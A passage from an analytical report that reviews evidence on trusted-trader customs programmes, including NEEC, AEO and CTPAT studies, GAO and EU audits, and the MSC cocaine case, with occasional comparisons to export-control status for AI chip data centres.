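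Carballo and colleagues also ran placebo tests, using entry dates one or two years before firms really joined. A gain at the false date would mean that future members were already pulling ahead. The false dates gave estimates of 0.144 and 0.160, neither statistically distinguishable from zero, while the real dates gave 0.694 and 0.601 for the same flows. This is decent evidence against a large earlier trend, although the false estimates are about as big as the smallest real ones. The test can't detect the Chile problem, which comes from the timing of shipments around the real date. They also compared only firms that joined within a year of each other, assuming that such firms have similar managers and ambitions. For 2013 and 2014 the estimate was 0.657. For 2012 and 2013 the paper gives 0.107 with a standard error of 0.216 and marks the result as highly significant, so at least one of these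 must be a misprint.

NEEC probably made members' exports grow somewhat faster. A gain near the bottom of the range in the table is easier to defend than the headline estimate.

### Inspections, waiting times and shipments

NEEC status reduced inspections. Carballo and colleagues counted a flow as inspected if officers physically checked something in every one of its customs declarations, and the share of inspected flows fell by 2.6 percentage points. They don't give the starting share, so the proportional reduction could be large or small. Clearance time fell by 2.6 percent, an estimate significant only at the 10 percent level. They describe the delays as "substantially shorter", which seems too strong, though CC firms already had quick clearance and there may have been little left to cut.

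Changes this small can't explain the export gain. In the Mexican data, a 1 percent cut in delay is associated with about 0.43 percent more exports, so a 2.6 percent cut would raise exports by about 1.1 percent. When Carballo and colleagues control for delay, the estimated effect of NEEC status on exports falls only from 0.549 to 0.540, and the effect on imports from 0.459 to 0.456. Express lanes, another of the benefits, made no measurable difference.

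They attribute the remainder to flexibility and reputation. Members sent 46.7 percent more shipments, which would make sense if reliable clearance let them ship whenever a customer asked. The estimated gain was also larger in distant countries (0.734) than in nearby ones (0.540), and larger in countries with their own AEO programme (0.559, against 0.459 elsewhere), where buyers are more likely to know what the certificate means. Neither gap is large compared with its margin of error. The part-year flaw would also produce extra shipments, because a flow that continues until December contains more shipments than one that ends in March.

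VEU status could save much more time for AI chips than NEEC did for its members, because it replaces a separate licence application for each shipment. NEEC shortened a customs check for firms that mostly had quick clearance already.

### Trade taken from other firms

Carballo and colleagues found no sign that members grew by taking customers from other Mexican exporters, which would have meant little gain for the country. If members had taken sales from rivals, the estimated effect should be largest when members are compared with firms selling similar goods in the same countries, because those firms would have shrunk. The estimate was 0.549 or 0.550 against such firms, depending on how narrowly they defined "similar", and 0.554 against firms selling other goods in other places.

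They also checked whether uncertified firms had begun to export through certified ones, which would inflate members' totals. This should happen most in trades that rely heavily on wholesalers, but members' gains were no larger there. CC firms' flows were also no more likely to disappear when NEEC firms sold the same product in the same market.

These tests cover only firms that had NEEC or CC status, about 3 percent of exporters, so they provide little evidence about firms that never qualified for either. The main estimate barely changes, from 0.549 to 0.535, when Carballo and colleagues add all the other exporters. They say that their later results, including the tests for lost sales, are also similar with all exporters included, but they leave those tables out of the paper. Firms that gave up before their first export do not appear in export records.

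An excluded firm could also be worse off without losing any customers, because it might wait longer at the port. Carballo and colleagues calculate that lighter checks on NEEC firms saved the customs agency about $520,000 a year in inspectors' pay, while assessing applications cost about $422,000 in officials' time. The net saving of nearly $100,000 assumes that the agency cuts its inspection hours instead of spending them on other firms' cargo. The study doesn't measure whether inspections of firms outside the programme rose.

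### Firm-level studies elsewhere

European evidence points to a much smaller gain. In *VIP Pass to Markets*, Emlinger and Guimbard (2024) followed 625 French manufacturers that became AEOs between 2008 and 2018. In 2008 the median future member had about 148 employees and €9 million of exports, compared with 11 employees and €60,000 for the median manufacturer that did not join. Emlinger and Guimbard therefore left out firms that never joined and compared each member's exports before and after certification, using firms that joined in other years to account for general trends.

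Emlinger and Guimbard found that a firm's exports of a given product to a given country rose by about 4 percent after certification, an estimate significant only at the 10 percent level. The rise was about 7 percent for exports to countries outside the European Union that had no agreement to recognise its AEO certificates. For exports within the Union and to countries with such an agreement, they found no significant effect, which they call surprising because officials there are supposed to honour the certificate. The gain was also concentrated on products that face technical or health rules at the destination, which they take as a sign that certification reduces the paperwork such rules create. They found no effect on a firm's total exports, total sales or workforce, though the estimate for total exports is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 4 percent.

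As in Mexico, a placebo test is only partly reassuring. When Emlinger and Guimbard dated certification a year too early, the estimate was 0.029, which is not statistically different from zero but is two-thirds of the actual estimate of 0.043. They also tried an instrumental-variable method, which needs a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its exports. They used the firm's exports in the previous year and the share of its sales made abroad, both of which plainly affect its exports. The result, 1.831, would mean that certification multiplied exports by about six.

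Zheng, Han and Liu (2024) studied Chinese firms in *Authorized economic operator certification and export stability*, using records from 2002 to 2013 and the staggered dates on which firms joined the trusted-trader programme. They found that certified firms were less likely to stop exporting, especially if they sold goods that officers inspect often or that need quick clearance. One would expect this pattern if lighter checks were responsible. However, firms that pass a check of their finances and compliance are probably less likely to fail anyway, so the result depends on how closely the uncertified comparison firms resemble them.

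Another Chinese case helps separate a certificate's value as a signal from the value of lighter checks. In April 2015 the tax authority began publishing a national list of firms with its top compliance rating. She, Yao and Zhao (2026), in *The Real Effects of Administrative Disclosure on Cross-Border Trade*, estimate that publication raised the listed firms' exports by 7.43 percent relative to their sales. Well-rated firms had received local privileges both before and after 2015, so the main change was that foreign buyers could see the rating. The gain was larger for small and young firms, which have less of a reputation. This supports the argument that an official certificate can help unknown companies, provided they can get one. One weakness is that She and colleagues had no ratings from before 2015, so they assumed that firms with the top rating that year would have earned it earlier.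 They still found a gain when they instead predicted the ratings from 2013 data.

The Indonesian evidence is weaker. Irfan (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia*, reports that certified firms imported 35 percent more. Irfan, who works for the customs agency, discusses the need for parallel trends before certification but doesn't test for them. Indonesia had issued only 161 certificates among more than 217,000 importers and exporters. Irfan also dropped the top 5 percent of import values to limit the influence of outliers, which probably removed many of the certified firms. One table shows 49 certified firms in 2014, the year before the programme began. Irfan cites a Brazilian study by Ballestero (2023) that found a gain of 14.8 percent, and a 2017 comparison of 217 countries by Prasongnijjakij that found no significant effect on border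 efficiency.

Korean researchers also report benefits. *The Effects of AEO Certification on Firm's Performance* (2016) follows firms over time, using a method meant to allow for hidden differences between them, and finds higher sales abroad and at home. The rise in domestic sales is a reason for caution, because it could reflect certified firms being better run as well as easier imports or a better reputation. Kim, Chung and Joo, in *Effects of AEO-MRA on the Performance of Exporters and Importers in Korea*, find better results too, but they use structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of links assumed in advance and can't show that certification caused those results.

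Claims with no comparison group are the least useful. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Customs Service* reports the agency's example of a smaller exporter whose sales rose by 216 percent and exports by 286 percent after it became an AEO. The firm had applied because an overseas buyer demanded it, so at least some of the new business may already have been expected.

### Agreements between customs agencies

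Bellezza and Staggs (2023), in *Secure and Trade-Efficient Borders?*, collected 147 agreements in which two countries recognise each other's trusted traders, beginning with one between the United States and New Zealand in 2007. They used gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether pairs with an agreement traded more than predicted. Their preliminary estimate is that these pairs traded 11 to 17 percent more, depending on the controls.

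The percentages come from an arithmetic error. The estimate behind the 17 percent is 1.31 on a logarithmic scale, and Bellezza and Staggs appear to have divided it by 7.6, the logarithm of trade for the median pair. Converted correctly, 1.31 means that an agreement makes trade 3.7 times as large, an implausibly large effect for a faster customs lane.

Such a large figure suggests that the estimate includes trade that existed before the agreements. Bellezza and Staggs describe fixed effects for each pair of countries and for each country in each year. These would absorb the influence of a shared border, which doesn't change, and of population, which has one value per country per year. Yet the paper reports separate estimates for both, so some of the fixed effects were probably missing. Without them, the model would compare pairs that signed agreements with pairs that didn't, and governments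 have good reason to sign first with their biggest trading partners. Bellezza and Staggs acknowledge that an omitted factor may drive both the agreements and the trade. Contrary to their expectations, the association was stronger among poorer countries, where they had thought customs agencies would struggle to deliver the benefits.

Emlinger and Guimbard's data allow a better test because they show which French firms held the certificate. After the Union signed an agreement with a country, certified firms' exports there rose by about 19 percent in value, while other firms' exports did not change. This is what one would expect if recognition worked as intended, and it does not suggest that uncertified firms lost sales. The result is less secure than it appears, because a placebo test that dated the agreement one year early gave an estimate of 0.141, compared with 0.175 for the actual date,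 although the placebo estimate was not statistically significant. Certified and uncertified firms both became more likely to enter a market after an agreement, but that increase had started the year before.

### Selection and members' conduct

There is much less evidence on conduct than on trade. Mexican customs records include whether officers found an irregularity in a shipment and whether it was serious. In a footnote, Carballo and colleagues compare the records from 2009 to 2011, before NEEC existed, for firms that later joined and firms that didn't. The future members already had fewer irregularities.

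Carballo and colleagues take this as evidence that the programme identifies trustworthy firms, and it does support the case for targeting. But because members already had good records before 2012, good records afterwards would not show that they had improved. Part of the result follows from the entry rules, since NEEC turns away applicants with poor records. The footnote gives no figures, so it is unclear how much better the future members were. Almost all of them had also held CC status, which reduced inspections and so gave officers fewer chances to find irregularities. On the other hand, the test counts whether a flow had any irregularity in a year, which would make large exporters look worse because they have more shipments in which something can go wrong.

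Carballo and colleagues don't show that certification improved firms' conduct. Their data run to 2014 and include irregularities, but they report no comparison of members' irregularities before and after joining. Only six firms failed to renew their NEEC status in the period, which could mean that members behaved well or that officials rarely refused renewal.

Lighter inspections of members would have distorted such a comparison anyway. Counting irregularities per inspection would correct for this only if officers chose shipments at random. If they mostly open a member's container when they have a specific suspicion, the rate per inspection could rise after certification even if conduct improved. Bellezza and Staggs say that reliable data on illicit trade don't exist, so they studied legal trade instead.

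## Audits and incident records: how often approved firms fail and what happens then

Trade records are a poor guide to whether approved firms obey the rules. Seizure records are better, and GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed them for CTPAT in January 2026. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain, mostly seizures of counterfeit goods, drugs and other banned items. CBP's own log linked about 1 percent of these incidents, roughly 2,200, to 480 CTPAT members, or about 4 percent of the membership. Members account for more than half of American imports by value, so being linked to only 1 percent of incidents looks like an excellent record.

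### Why 1 percent flatters the members

Express parcel services account for 81 percent of the incidents (about 174,000). A $50 parcel containing a fake watch and a container carrying a ton of cocaine each count as one incident, so members' share of import value is a poor guide to how many of these incidents to expect from them. Without the parcels, about 41,000 incidents remain. If none of the members' incidents involved parcels, members account for about 5 percent of the remainder.

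CBP also changed what it recorded. Member incidents in the log rose from 245 in fiscal year 2023 to 1,043 in 2024, by the log's count of incident types. CBP officials told GAO that around this time they began to include fentanyl precursor chemicals and small trademark violations. The figures support the trademark part of that explanation. The log contains only two intellectual property cases for the four years to 2023, although CBP recorded more than 76,000 counterfeit incidents across the whole supply chain in that period. It contains 374 for 2024 alone. Entries for sea carriers rose from 37 to 417 in a year when all incidents involving sea carriers rose by only 8 percent.

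The part of the officials' explanation about precursors is harder to see in the figures. Members' drug cases fell from 200 to 99 in 2024, so either staff logged precursors under another heading or there were few of them. The "other" category, which includes ammunition and unsafe consumer products, rose from 16 cases to 371, and the officials' explanation doesn't obviously cover that increase.

The change makes the five-year averages misleading. About half of the members' incidents over the whole period involved drugs, but the proportion was 81 percent in the first four years and 9 percent in the fifth. The 2024 figures are probably the best guide to members' share of incidents, because staff were counting more of the things that CBP seizes by then. That year, members were involved in about 1,000 of 45,000 incidents, or a little over 2 percent. Without the parcels, their share was about 8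 percent.

Even the 2024 log is incomplete. Headquarters staff compile it by searching CBP's seizure database each day for members' names, so it misses incidents in which officers seized nothing. It also misses incidents that field offices discover or members report themselves, which staff record as notes in a different system. CBP's acting director for the programme told GAO that, to his knowledge, members seldom report their own incidents, but officials could not give a number. In the log, 39 percent of entries have no description of the goods.

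Other features of the log are unfair to members. Staff make a separate entry for every member connected with a seizure, so one shipment of marijuana can appear several times. They also make entries before anyone has established fault. Of the 480 members in the log, 153 are customs brokers, who mainly prepare and file import paperwork, and many of them may have done nothing wrong. GAO thought the total might be an undercount, but the 4 percent figure includes every firm connected with an incident, whether or not it broke the rules.

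Even a perfect log would be subject to detection bias, because officers find less where they look less. Suppose members send half of all cargo other than parcels and break the rules exactly as often as everyone else. If officers inspected all firms equally, members would account for half of the violations found. If officers opened other firms' shipments eleven times as often, members would account for one in twelve, or about 8 percent, which was their actual share in 2024. With the invented inspection rates used earlier to illustrate targeting, 1 percent for approved firms and 23.5 percent for others, their share would be 4 percent.

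The incident figures are therefore consistent with members being much more careful than anyone else or, if the gap in inspections is that wide, no more careful. The bias is weaker for seizures that begin with a tip, because officers with good information will search a member as readily as anyone else. Random inspections would avoid the bias, but GAO's analysis contains no results from them.

### What CBP does after an incident

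Under CBP's written procedure, headquarters staff who find a member's name in the seizure database log the incident and tell their supervisors. A supply chain security specialist then asks the member for documents and may visit its premises. In every case, the guidance requires a "post-incident analysis" in which staff decide how far each member was to blame and whether CBP should suspend or remove it.

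In practice, CBP carried out 35 of these analyses over five years in which there were about 2,200 incidents. Officials said staff do one only when the programme's leaders request it after reviewing initial information from the member. They called the written guidance outdated and said they had begun discussing a new version in April 2025. A short inquiry may well be enough when an airline has unknowingly carried a passenger's khat, a mild stimulant that is illegal in the United States. But CBP has no written test for which incidents need the full analysis or when a member should lose its status. Officials decide case by case, and said they try to help a member fix its weaknesses before punishing it.

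CBP's records show 166 suspensions and removals, which GAO divides by the 480 members with incidents to get a rate of 35 percent. The records are too poor to support that figure. GAO found 30 instances in which CBP seemed to have entered the same suspension more than once, and seven missing records. If each of those 30 instances added one extra entry, the rate drops to 28 percent. At least one field was blank in 99 of the 166 records, and 59 did not give the type of incident. GAO decided that the data were not reliable enough to answer its question about enforcement.

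GAO read the files of five randomly selected members with incidents. For eight incidents, staff had written that they would not investigate, without giving a reason. Officers linked one of the five members, an air carrier, to a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021, but CBP left its status unchanged. The carrier then had 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it had an incident the same day. By the end of September 2024, it had had 76 incidents since its reinstatement, and GAO found no sign of further action against it.

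That is about one and a half incidents a month before the suspension and at least a dozen a month after it. Some of the increase must come from wider recording in 2024, since logged incidents for all member air carriers quadrupled that year. GAO doesn't give the carrier's size or describe the later seizures, and a big airline carrying thousands of strangers' packages will have some incidents however careful it is. Still, nobody can judge from the file whether 37 incidents was too many for this carrier, because CBP had never defined a tolerable number.

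The deterrence condition depends partly on the chance that a firm loses its status once officials catch it. Based on the suspension records, which are limited evidence, that chance is 6 to 8 percent per logged incident. For this carrier it was one in 38, counting incidents up to the suspension. CBP officials told GAO that they don't forecast the staff time needed for incidents, in part because they don't expect members to have any.

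### What earlier audits found

GAO has criticised CTPAT for most of the programme's life. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that CBP gave firms benefits before checking them. At first, a firm received benefits as soon as CBP had its signed agreement, before anyone had read its security profile. From February 2004, CBP reviewed the profile and the firm's customs record first, but a site visit still came later, if at all. CBP had meant to validate every member within three years, but by then it had validated about 10 percent.

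The specialist and the company agreed before each visit on what it would cover, which was usually only a few of the measures the company had claimed. CBP replied that GAO was placing too much weight on validation, because CTPAT was a voluntary partnership and not a way of confirming that importers complied with a regulation. But CBP offered members fewer inspections as well as training and advice, so it needed some evidence that their cargo was safer before inspecting less of it.

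Congress dealt with much of this in 2006, when it capped the benefits of unvalidated importers and set deadlines for visits. When GAO reported again in April 2008, the weak point was the quality of the checks. Specialists recorded their findings on an electronic form that filled in "no" for any question they left blank. If the form showed "no" for a question about warehouse fencing, for example, a manager could not tell whether the fence was missing or the specialist had never asked. GAO also recommended that specialists follow up when they told a company to improve its security, and that they review any outside audits the company already had. CBP later carried out these recommendations.

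In February 2017, GAO tried to find out whether members were getting the benefits CBP had promised them. It obtained five years of data on how often CBP examined members' and non-members' shipments, how often it held them at the port and how long it took to release them. The data were unreliable. CBP had been using the same reporting tool since 2012, so it could not be sure that members had consistently received fewer examinations, a benefit it had advertised. A separate computer system had been altering the dates of members' certifications since an update in August 2015, but field offices kept their own records and still completed the required visits.

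CBP spent the next two years fixing the problems, and GAO closed its recommendation in March 2019 after staff had corrected the accounts of members whose status was wrong in the system.

The 2017 finding makes the incident figures harder to interpret. If members were examined almost as often as other firms, their low share of incidents is decent evidence of good conduct, but CTPAT was not delivering its main benefit of fewer examinations. If they were examined far less often, they received that benefit, but their low share of incidents is much weaker evidence of good conduct.

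Over these audits CBP got much better at visiting its members, but it has made far less progress on measuring whether the visits achieve anything. GAO asked for outcome measures in 2003, 2005 and 2008, and in January 2026 it was still asking for a five-year plan that included some. CBP last published a strategic plan for CTPAT in November 2004. GAO noted that, with proper measures, CBP might find that members' involvement in incidents had not improved and that it should stop lowering their risk scores.

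### The European audit

European customs authorities have a similar problem across 27 countries. In Special Report 13/2023, the European Court of Auditors (2023) examined how the European Commission and customs authorities in five member states, including Ireland, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, run the AEO scheme. AEOs handle more than 80 percent of the European Union's exports and about three-quarters of its imports.

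The law bars firms that have committed "serious" or "repeated" infringements of customs and tax rules, but it doesn't define those words. The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023) quotes Ildikó Gáll-Pelcz, the member of the court responsible for the audit, who said that each country the auditors visited interpreted the words differently. Ireland had no clear definition and judged each infringement separately. The auditors found no major problems there and praised the close cooperation between Irish officials and traders. But an approval from one country is supposed to be valid throughout the EU, so if one authority overlooks an infringement that another would punish, the firm keeps its lighter checks in every member state.

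Benefits were uneven too. Marchal reports in *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied* that only 60 percent of the AEOs that answered the auditors' survey had noticed fewer customs controls. Some countries gave the benefits only to firms with particular roles in the supply chain. Ireland did not automatically recognise AEOs approved elsewhere, so those firms had to tell Irish officials about their status to get some of the benefits.

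The auditors could not establish how often customs authorities withdraw the status. National authorities are supposed to enter every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared electronic system, but they don't do so consistently. Countries also don't have to send the Commission data on the scheme's performance, and the number that did varied between 9 and 26. As with CTPAT, the records are weakest on withdrawals, which matter most for deterrence.

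In *The Authorised Economic Operators*, the European Commission accepted all the recommendations, with a target date of 2025. It agreed to explain "serious and repeated infringements" in its guidance, but would not commit to the content of future laws. It also pointed out that national governments are responsible for recording suspensions and granting benefits, and that it can monitor them but cannot compel them to produce results. Since 2021 it has checked data quality and told countries what to correct.

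The Commission's 2023 proposal for a wider reform of customs law would add a new "Trust and Check" status. Parltrack's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority* summarises a rule that customs authorities should suspend a Trust and Check trader involved in fraud or a serious infringement. The rule would make suspension the normal response, but "serious" would still need a definition.

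### The cocaine on the MSC Gayane

The best-documented case of a large member losing its status is that of the shipping line MSC. The Maritime Executive's *MSC's Preferential Customs Status Suspended Over Cocaine Bust* (2019) ranked it second in the world, and it has since become the largest. On 17 June 2019, more than 100 officers met its container ship MSC Gayane in Philadelphia and found almost 20 tons of cocaine, worth over $1 billion, in seven containers. It was the largest maritime drug seizure in American history.

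*How a cocaine-smuggling cartel infiltrated the world's biggest shipping company* (2022), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Buenos Aires Times and based on more than 100 interviews, explains how the cocaine got aboard. At least eight of the 22 crew members took part. As the ship sailed along the west coast of South America at night, speedboats drew up beside it, and the second mate lifted nets of cocaine aboard with the ship's crane. The men cut the seals on selected containers, packed the drugs among the wine and nuts, and closed the doors with counterfeit seals bearing the company's logo.

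CTPAT's criteria require members to control their seals and screen their staff. Here the first officer led the operation on board. He was in charge of the cargo and the crew's schedule, so he could put his accomplices on duty together. The crew could also look up where each container was going, which investigators said helped them choose ones that customs officers were less likely to search. An AI data centre would face a similar risk from employees who knew which of its records officials read.

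American agents built their case from European intelligence, informants and temperature readings showing that someone had opened refrigerated containers at sea. Routine inspection did not uncover the scheme. British police had caught men collecting cocaine thrown from another MSC ship in 2010, and Montenegrin police reports in 2013 and 2015 named the company's ships as a channel for Balkan gangs. Jan Janse, the police chief for the port of Rotterdam, said officers from three countries warned MSC's management around 2016. MSC has no record of such a meeting in Geneva that year. Janse believes the company did respond, by adding security measures and changing its crewing agency in the region.

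CBP had reason to act against MSC earlier in 2019. In February, agents found 3,200 pounds of cocaine on the MSC Carlotta in Newark, the port's largest drug seizure in 25 years, and on 19 March they found more than half a ton on the MSC Desiree in Philadelphia. MSC kept its trusted status after both. CBP suspended that status within days of the Gayane seizure. The suspension was for 90 days, according to FreightWaves' *How shipping giant MSC reacted to billion-dollar cocaine bust*.

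In a notice to customers, MSC stressed that CBP had suspended its certificate, not revoked it. The company predicted minimal disruption, with perhaps some extra inspections of containers from South and Central America. FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship (with video)* cites a customs expert who agreed that the impact would be low, because membership is voluntary and MSC could keep trading.

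MSC may have been too optimistic about the suspension. Panjiva's *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated* found that MSC carried 5.6 percent less volume to the United States in August 2019 than a year earlier, while volume across all lines fell 0.7 percent. MSC's shipments from Central and South America fell 38.6 percent. Shippers had other reasons to avoid MSC that summer, including the publicity and the risk that agents would detain another of its ships, so it is unknown how much of the loss the suspension caused. Still, the drop suggests that trusted status can matter more to a carrier's customers than the carrier admits.

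CBP restored the status after it completed an investigation, but the rest of the government's case was only beginning. Agents had seized the ship on 4 July, and MSC had to put up $10 million in cash and a $40 million bond to get it back. CBP also sought penalties of more than $700 million for the three seizures, at the statutory rate of $1,000 an ounce. Officials offered to reduce the penalties substantially if MSC accepted new security measures, such as polygraph tests for crews, but by late 2020 the company had decided to contest them. All eight crew members pleaded guilty and received sentences totalling 50 years, according to FreightWaves' *Shipping giant MSC faces more fallout from cocaine cases*. In December 2022 the penalties were still in dispute, and prosecutors were preparing a case for forfeiting the ship.

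MSC says it was a victim. Prosecutors have not accused its leaders of involvement, and its own inquiry concluded that most of the cocaine could not have come aboard at sea, which would lessen its employees' role in the crime. An American official told Bloomberg that this finding contradicts what the court established when it sentenced the crew. MSC said it would spend more than $100 million on security, including guards, remotely monitored cameras and containers that raise an alarm when opened. Bloomberg also reported that the company no longer uses Montenegrin sailors on ships that pass through the Panama Canal. The threat of losing a ship and paying hundreds of millions of dollars probably did more to prompt these changes than three months without CTPAT benefits.

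### Whether large members keep their status more easily

CBP suspended MSC, one of the largest carriers in the world, within days of a seizure of nearly 20 tons of cocaine, so large firms are not simply untouchable. But it had not suspended MSC after two earlier seizures that were already very large by the standards of the ports concerned. A small trucking company could hardly have had three such seizures in five months, so there is no small firm to compare MSC with.

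The incident log allows a rougher comparison between types of member. The figures below are GAO's counts for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Each entry links one member to one incident, so there are more entries than incidents.

| Type of member | Members with incidents | Entries | Entries per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air carrier | 31 | 888 | 28.6 |
| Sea carrier | 34 | 654 | 19.2 |
| Rail carrier | 22 | 208 | 9.5 |
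| Highway carrier, Canadian border | 71 | 240 | 3.4 |
| Customs broker | 153 | 331 | 2.2 |
| Importer | 49 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Highway carrier, Mexican border | 58 | 66 | 1.1 |

Air and sea carriers, which tend to be large, are less than 1 percent of members but account for about 60 percent of the incident entries. If CBP suspended members in proportion to their incidents, these carriers would account for most enforcement actions. Yet GAO found that most enforcement actions with a recorded location concerned the south-western border, which involves few ships or aircraft. The trucking firms that cross that border had barely more than one incident entry each.

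On its face, this suggests that CBP is quicker to suspend a small trucker than an airline. There are decent reasons it might be. Most of the enforcement actions with a known cause involved drug smuggling, a far more serious offence than the trademark violations that added many entries to the log in 2024. A trucker is also more likely to be responsible for what officers find in the truck than an airline is for the contents of one package among thousands. The members suspended over border incidents also probably included some railways, importers or factories, as well as truckers.

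The available data can't show whether large members keep their status more easily. A fair test would compare members with similar offences and similar blame, and allow for how much cargo each one moves. But CBP's records contain no finding of blame for almost all incidents and no reliable list of suspensions, and GAO did not break down enforcement by the size or type of member. The cases GAO read point to a narrower problem, which is that a member can accumulate dozens of minor incidents without CBP ever having to explain why it is still trusted.

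Suspending a CTPAT member is also fairly mild, since the firm can keep trading under ordinary checks. If CBP hesitates to do that, export officials might hesitate more to withdraw VEU status from a data centre whose customers are waiting for its next chip delivery.

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations in 2026. The recommendations include written criteria for investigating and punishing members, and a requirement that staff record their reasons whenever they decide to leave a member's status unchanged.

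## Costs, membership and smaller firms

The complaint that trusted-trader programmes entrench larger firms holds if small companies can't afford to qualify and then lose business to larger ones that can. Auditors look at members, so their findings don't show whether this happens to firms outside the programmes. Surveys and membership counts give some evidence on both the cost of qualifying and the lost business, though nearly everyone who answered the surveys worked for a member.

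### What certification costs

The IDB surveyed about 140 certified firms in Latin America. According to Carballo and colleagues, the median firm spent $22,500 to become certified, and reported costs ranged from under $5,000 to over $1 million. The differences depended mostly on the size of a firm's premises and how much security it had to add. Keeping the status cost the median firm another $10,000 a year, and the range was $2,000 to $100,000.

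Spread over five years, the median entry cost is $14,500 a year. If the status saves a firm $50 per shipment, which is an assumed figure, the firm needs 290 shipments a year to break even, or between five and six a week. On these figures, the importer with 500 shipments a year, which couldn't justify paying $90,000 a year in the earlier example, would come out $10,500 a year ahead.

The threshold depends heavily on the $50 saving per shipment. It is 1,450 shipments if the saving is $10, and 73 if it is $200. The Mexican evidence suggests a small saving. Inspections there fell by 2.6 percentage points, which would save $5.20 a shipment if an inspection costs $200, and raise the threshold to nearly 2,800 shipments. That is probably too pessimistic for a newcomer, because most of the Mexican firms already had light checks before they moved up, and the study counted inspected trade flows, not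 shipments.

The IDB's sample leaves out firms that looked at the cost and gave up, so the median probably understates what non-members would have to pay to join. A company that needs to spend $1 million on its premises and $100,000 a year on guards would have to make 6,000 shipments a year to justify the expense if it saved $50 on each.

How much these costs hurt small firms depends on whether the costs fall with firm size. The best evidence is a survey that CBP commissioned from the University of Virginia, *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey* (Diop and Hartman, 2007). It asked CTPAT members what they had spent on nine kinds of improvement and sorted the answers by company revenue. The table gives the averages for three of the nine, and the last column adds up all nine.

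| Annual revenue | Physical security | Programme staff | In-house training | All nine items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | $16,739 | $9,808 | $2,628 | $57,218 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $23,160 | $24,220 | $4,200 | $152,305 |
| $100 million to $10 billion | $43,718 | $39,523 | $12,778 | $244,413 |
| $10 billion or more | $98,673 | $67,317 | $20,588 | $428,024 |

The totals are too high for a typical member, since few firms paid for all nine items and each average covers only firms that could estimate the cost. Comparing the rows is more useful. A firm with $5 million in revenue that paid the average for every item would spend 1.1 percent of a year's revenue. A firm with $1 billion would spend 0.02 percent, so the small firm's share of revenue is nearly fifty times as large. Costs rise with size, but far more slowly than revenue, as a theory of size thresholds requires.

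The figures in the bottom row are doubtful. About 23 percent of respondents reported revenue of $10 billion or more, and only 6 percent reported between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the respondents were typical, almost 1,400 CTPAT members had revenue of at least $10 billion, which is probably more than the number of such companies in the world. Many were presumably subsidiaries that gave their parent's revenue. The pattern is just as clear in the other three rows.

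The 2007 survey gives a rough check on the IDB's figure for upkeep. The median importer spent $2,000 on supply-chain security in its last full year before joining and expected to spend $10,000 in 2007. This $8,000 increase is close to the $10,000 that Latin American firms reported. The average for 2007 was about $70,000, so a few importers were spending far more than the rest.

Half of the members in 2007 had already met all or most of the criteria before they joined. Certification was cheaper for them than for a firm starting from nothing, which supports the argument that a certificate can separate careful firms from careless ones. It also means that the share of members who called entry very or somewhat easy (59 percent) can't be generalised to non-members.

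### Who has joined

Mexico's NEEC has the most lopsided membership, with 1.4 percent of exporters accounting for over 40 percent of exports. Nearly all its members came from the older CC scheme, which admitted firms on import volume alone, so that size requirement probably had a large influence on which firms later joined NEEC.

Published counts elsewhere give less information about firm size. Carballo and colleagues report about 4,200 certified importers and exporters in the United States and about 350 in Japan. CBP sorts its members by line of business, not by size, and neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom seems to publish a breakdown by size. The French study compares AEOs with other firms by size, but it covers only manufacturers in one country.

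The last good data on the size of CTPAT members therefore come from the 2007 survey. About 32 percent of the members that responded had revenue under $10 million, and 10 percent had less than $1 million. But only a quarter of those under $10 million were importers, while a third were carriers and over a third were service providers such as customs brokers. Among members with revenue between $100 million and $10 billion, three-quarters were importers. These shares imply that only about one in seven of the importers that responded had revenue under $10 million.

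Large importers join CTPAT to speed up their own cargo, while smaller trucking companies and brokers join largely because they work for those importers.

In 2018 and 2019, 772 firms joined CTPAT and 1,235 withdrew, according to *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021). Importers accounted for nearly half of the gap, with 129 joining and 348 withdrawing. Among trucking companies on the Canadian and Mexican borders, excluding Mexican long-haul firms, 317 joined and 402 withdrew. Some of the firms that withdrew must have merged, closed or stopped trading across the border, and CBP's figures don't separate them from firms that decided the status wasn't worth having.

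### How members judge the bargain

CBP paid for the 2007 survey, and 1,756 of 5,965 members (29 percent) answered at least part of it. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the 2020 successor, which the consultancy CT Strategies ran with the University of Houston. Former CTPAT officials helped write its questions. In total, 3,279 of 9,907 contacts (33 percent) completed it. Both surveys were anonymous, which should have encouraged frank answers. Neither covered firms that had left, been refused or never applied.

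The share of members who thought that the benefits exceeded the costs rose from 33 percent in 2007 to 51 percent in 2020, but part of the rise comes from a change in who answered. American importers fell from 54 to 37 percent of respondents, and foreign manufacturers, the most satisfied group, rose from 7 to 23 percent. Weighting the 2020 answers by the 2007 mix of respondents gives about 47 percent, so the change in mix accounts for around 4 of the 18 points.

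A bigger part of the increase came from a fall in the share of undecided members. In 2007, when the programme was young, 26 percent said it was too early to tell, compared with 8 percent in 2020. Among members with an opinion, the share who saw a net benefit still rose, but by less, from 44 to 55 percent.

The 2020 figure is also too favourable because it leaves out firms that had withdrawn. If all 1,235 firms that withdrew in 2018 and 2019 had thought the costs too high, adding them to the membership would cut the favourable share from 51 to about 46 percent and raise the unfavourable share from 12 to about 21 percent. That is the worst case for those two years, but firms had also left in earlier years.

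Other answers changed little or got worse. In both surveys, 96 percent of members said they would definitely or probably stay. The share that had never considered leaving fell from 91.5 to 83 percent. Among 2020 respondents who had considered leaving, 87 percent blamed growing requirements, costs or workload. CBP had introduced new security criteria that year, during the pandemic, so the 2020 answers may have been unusually negative.

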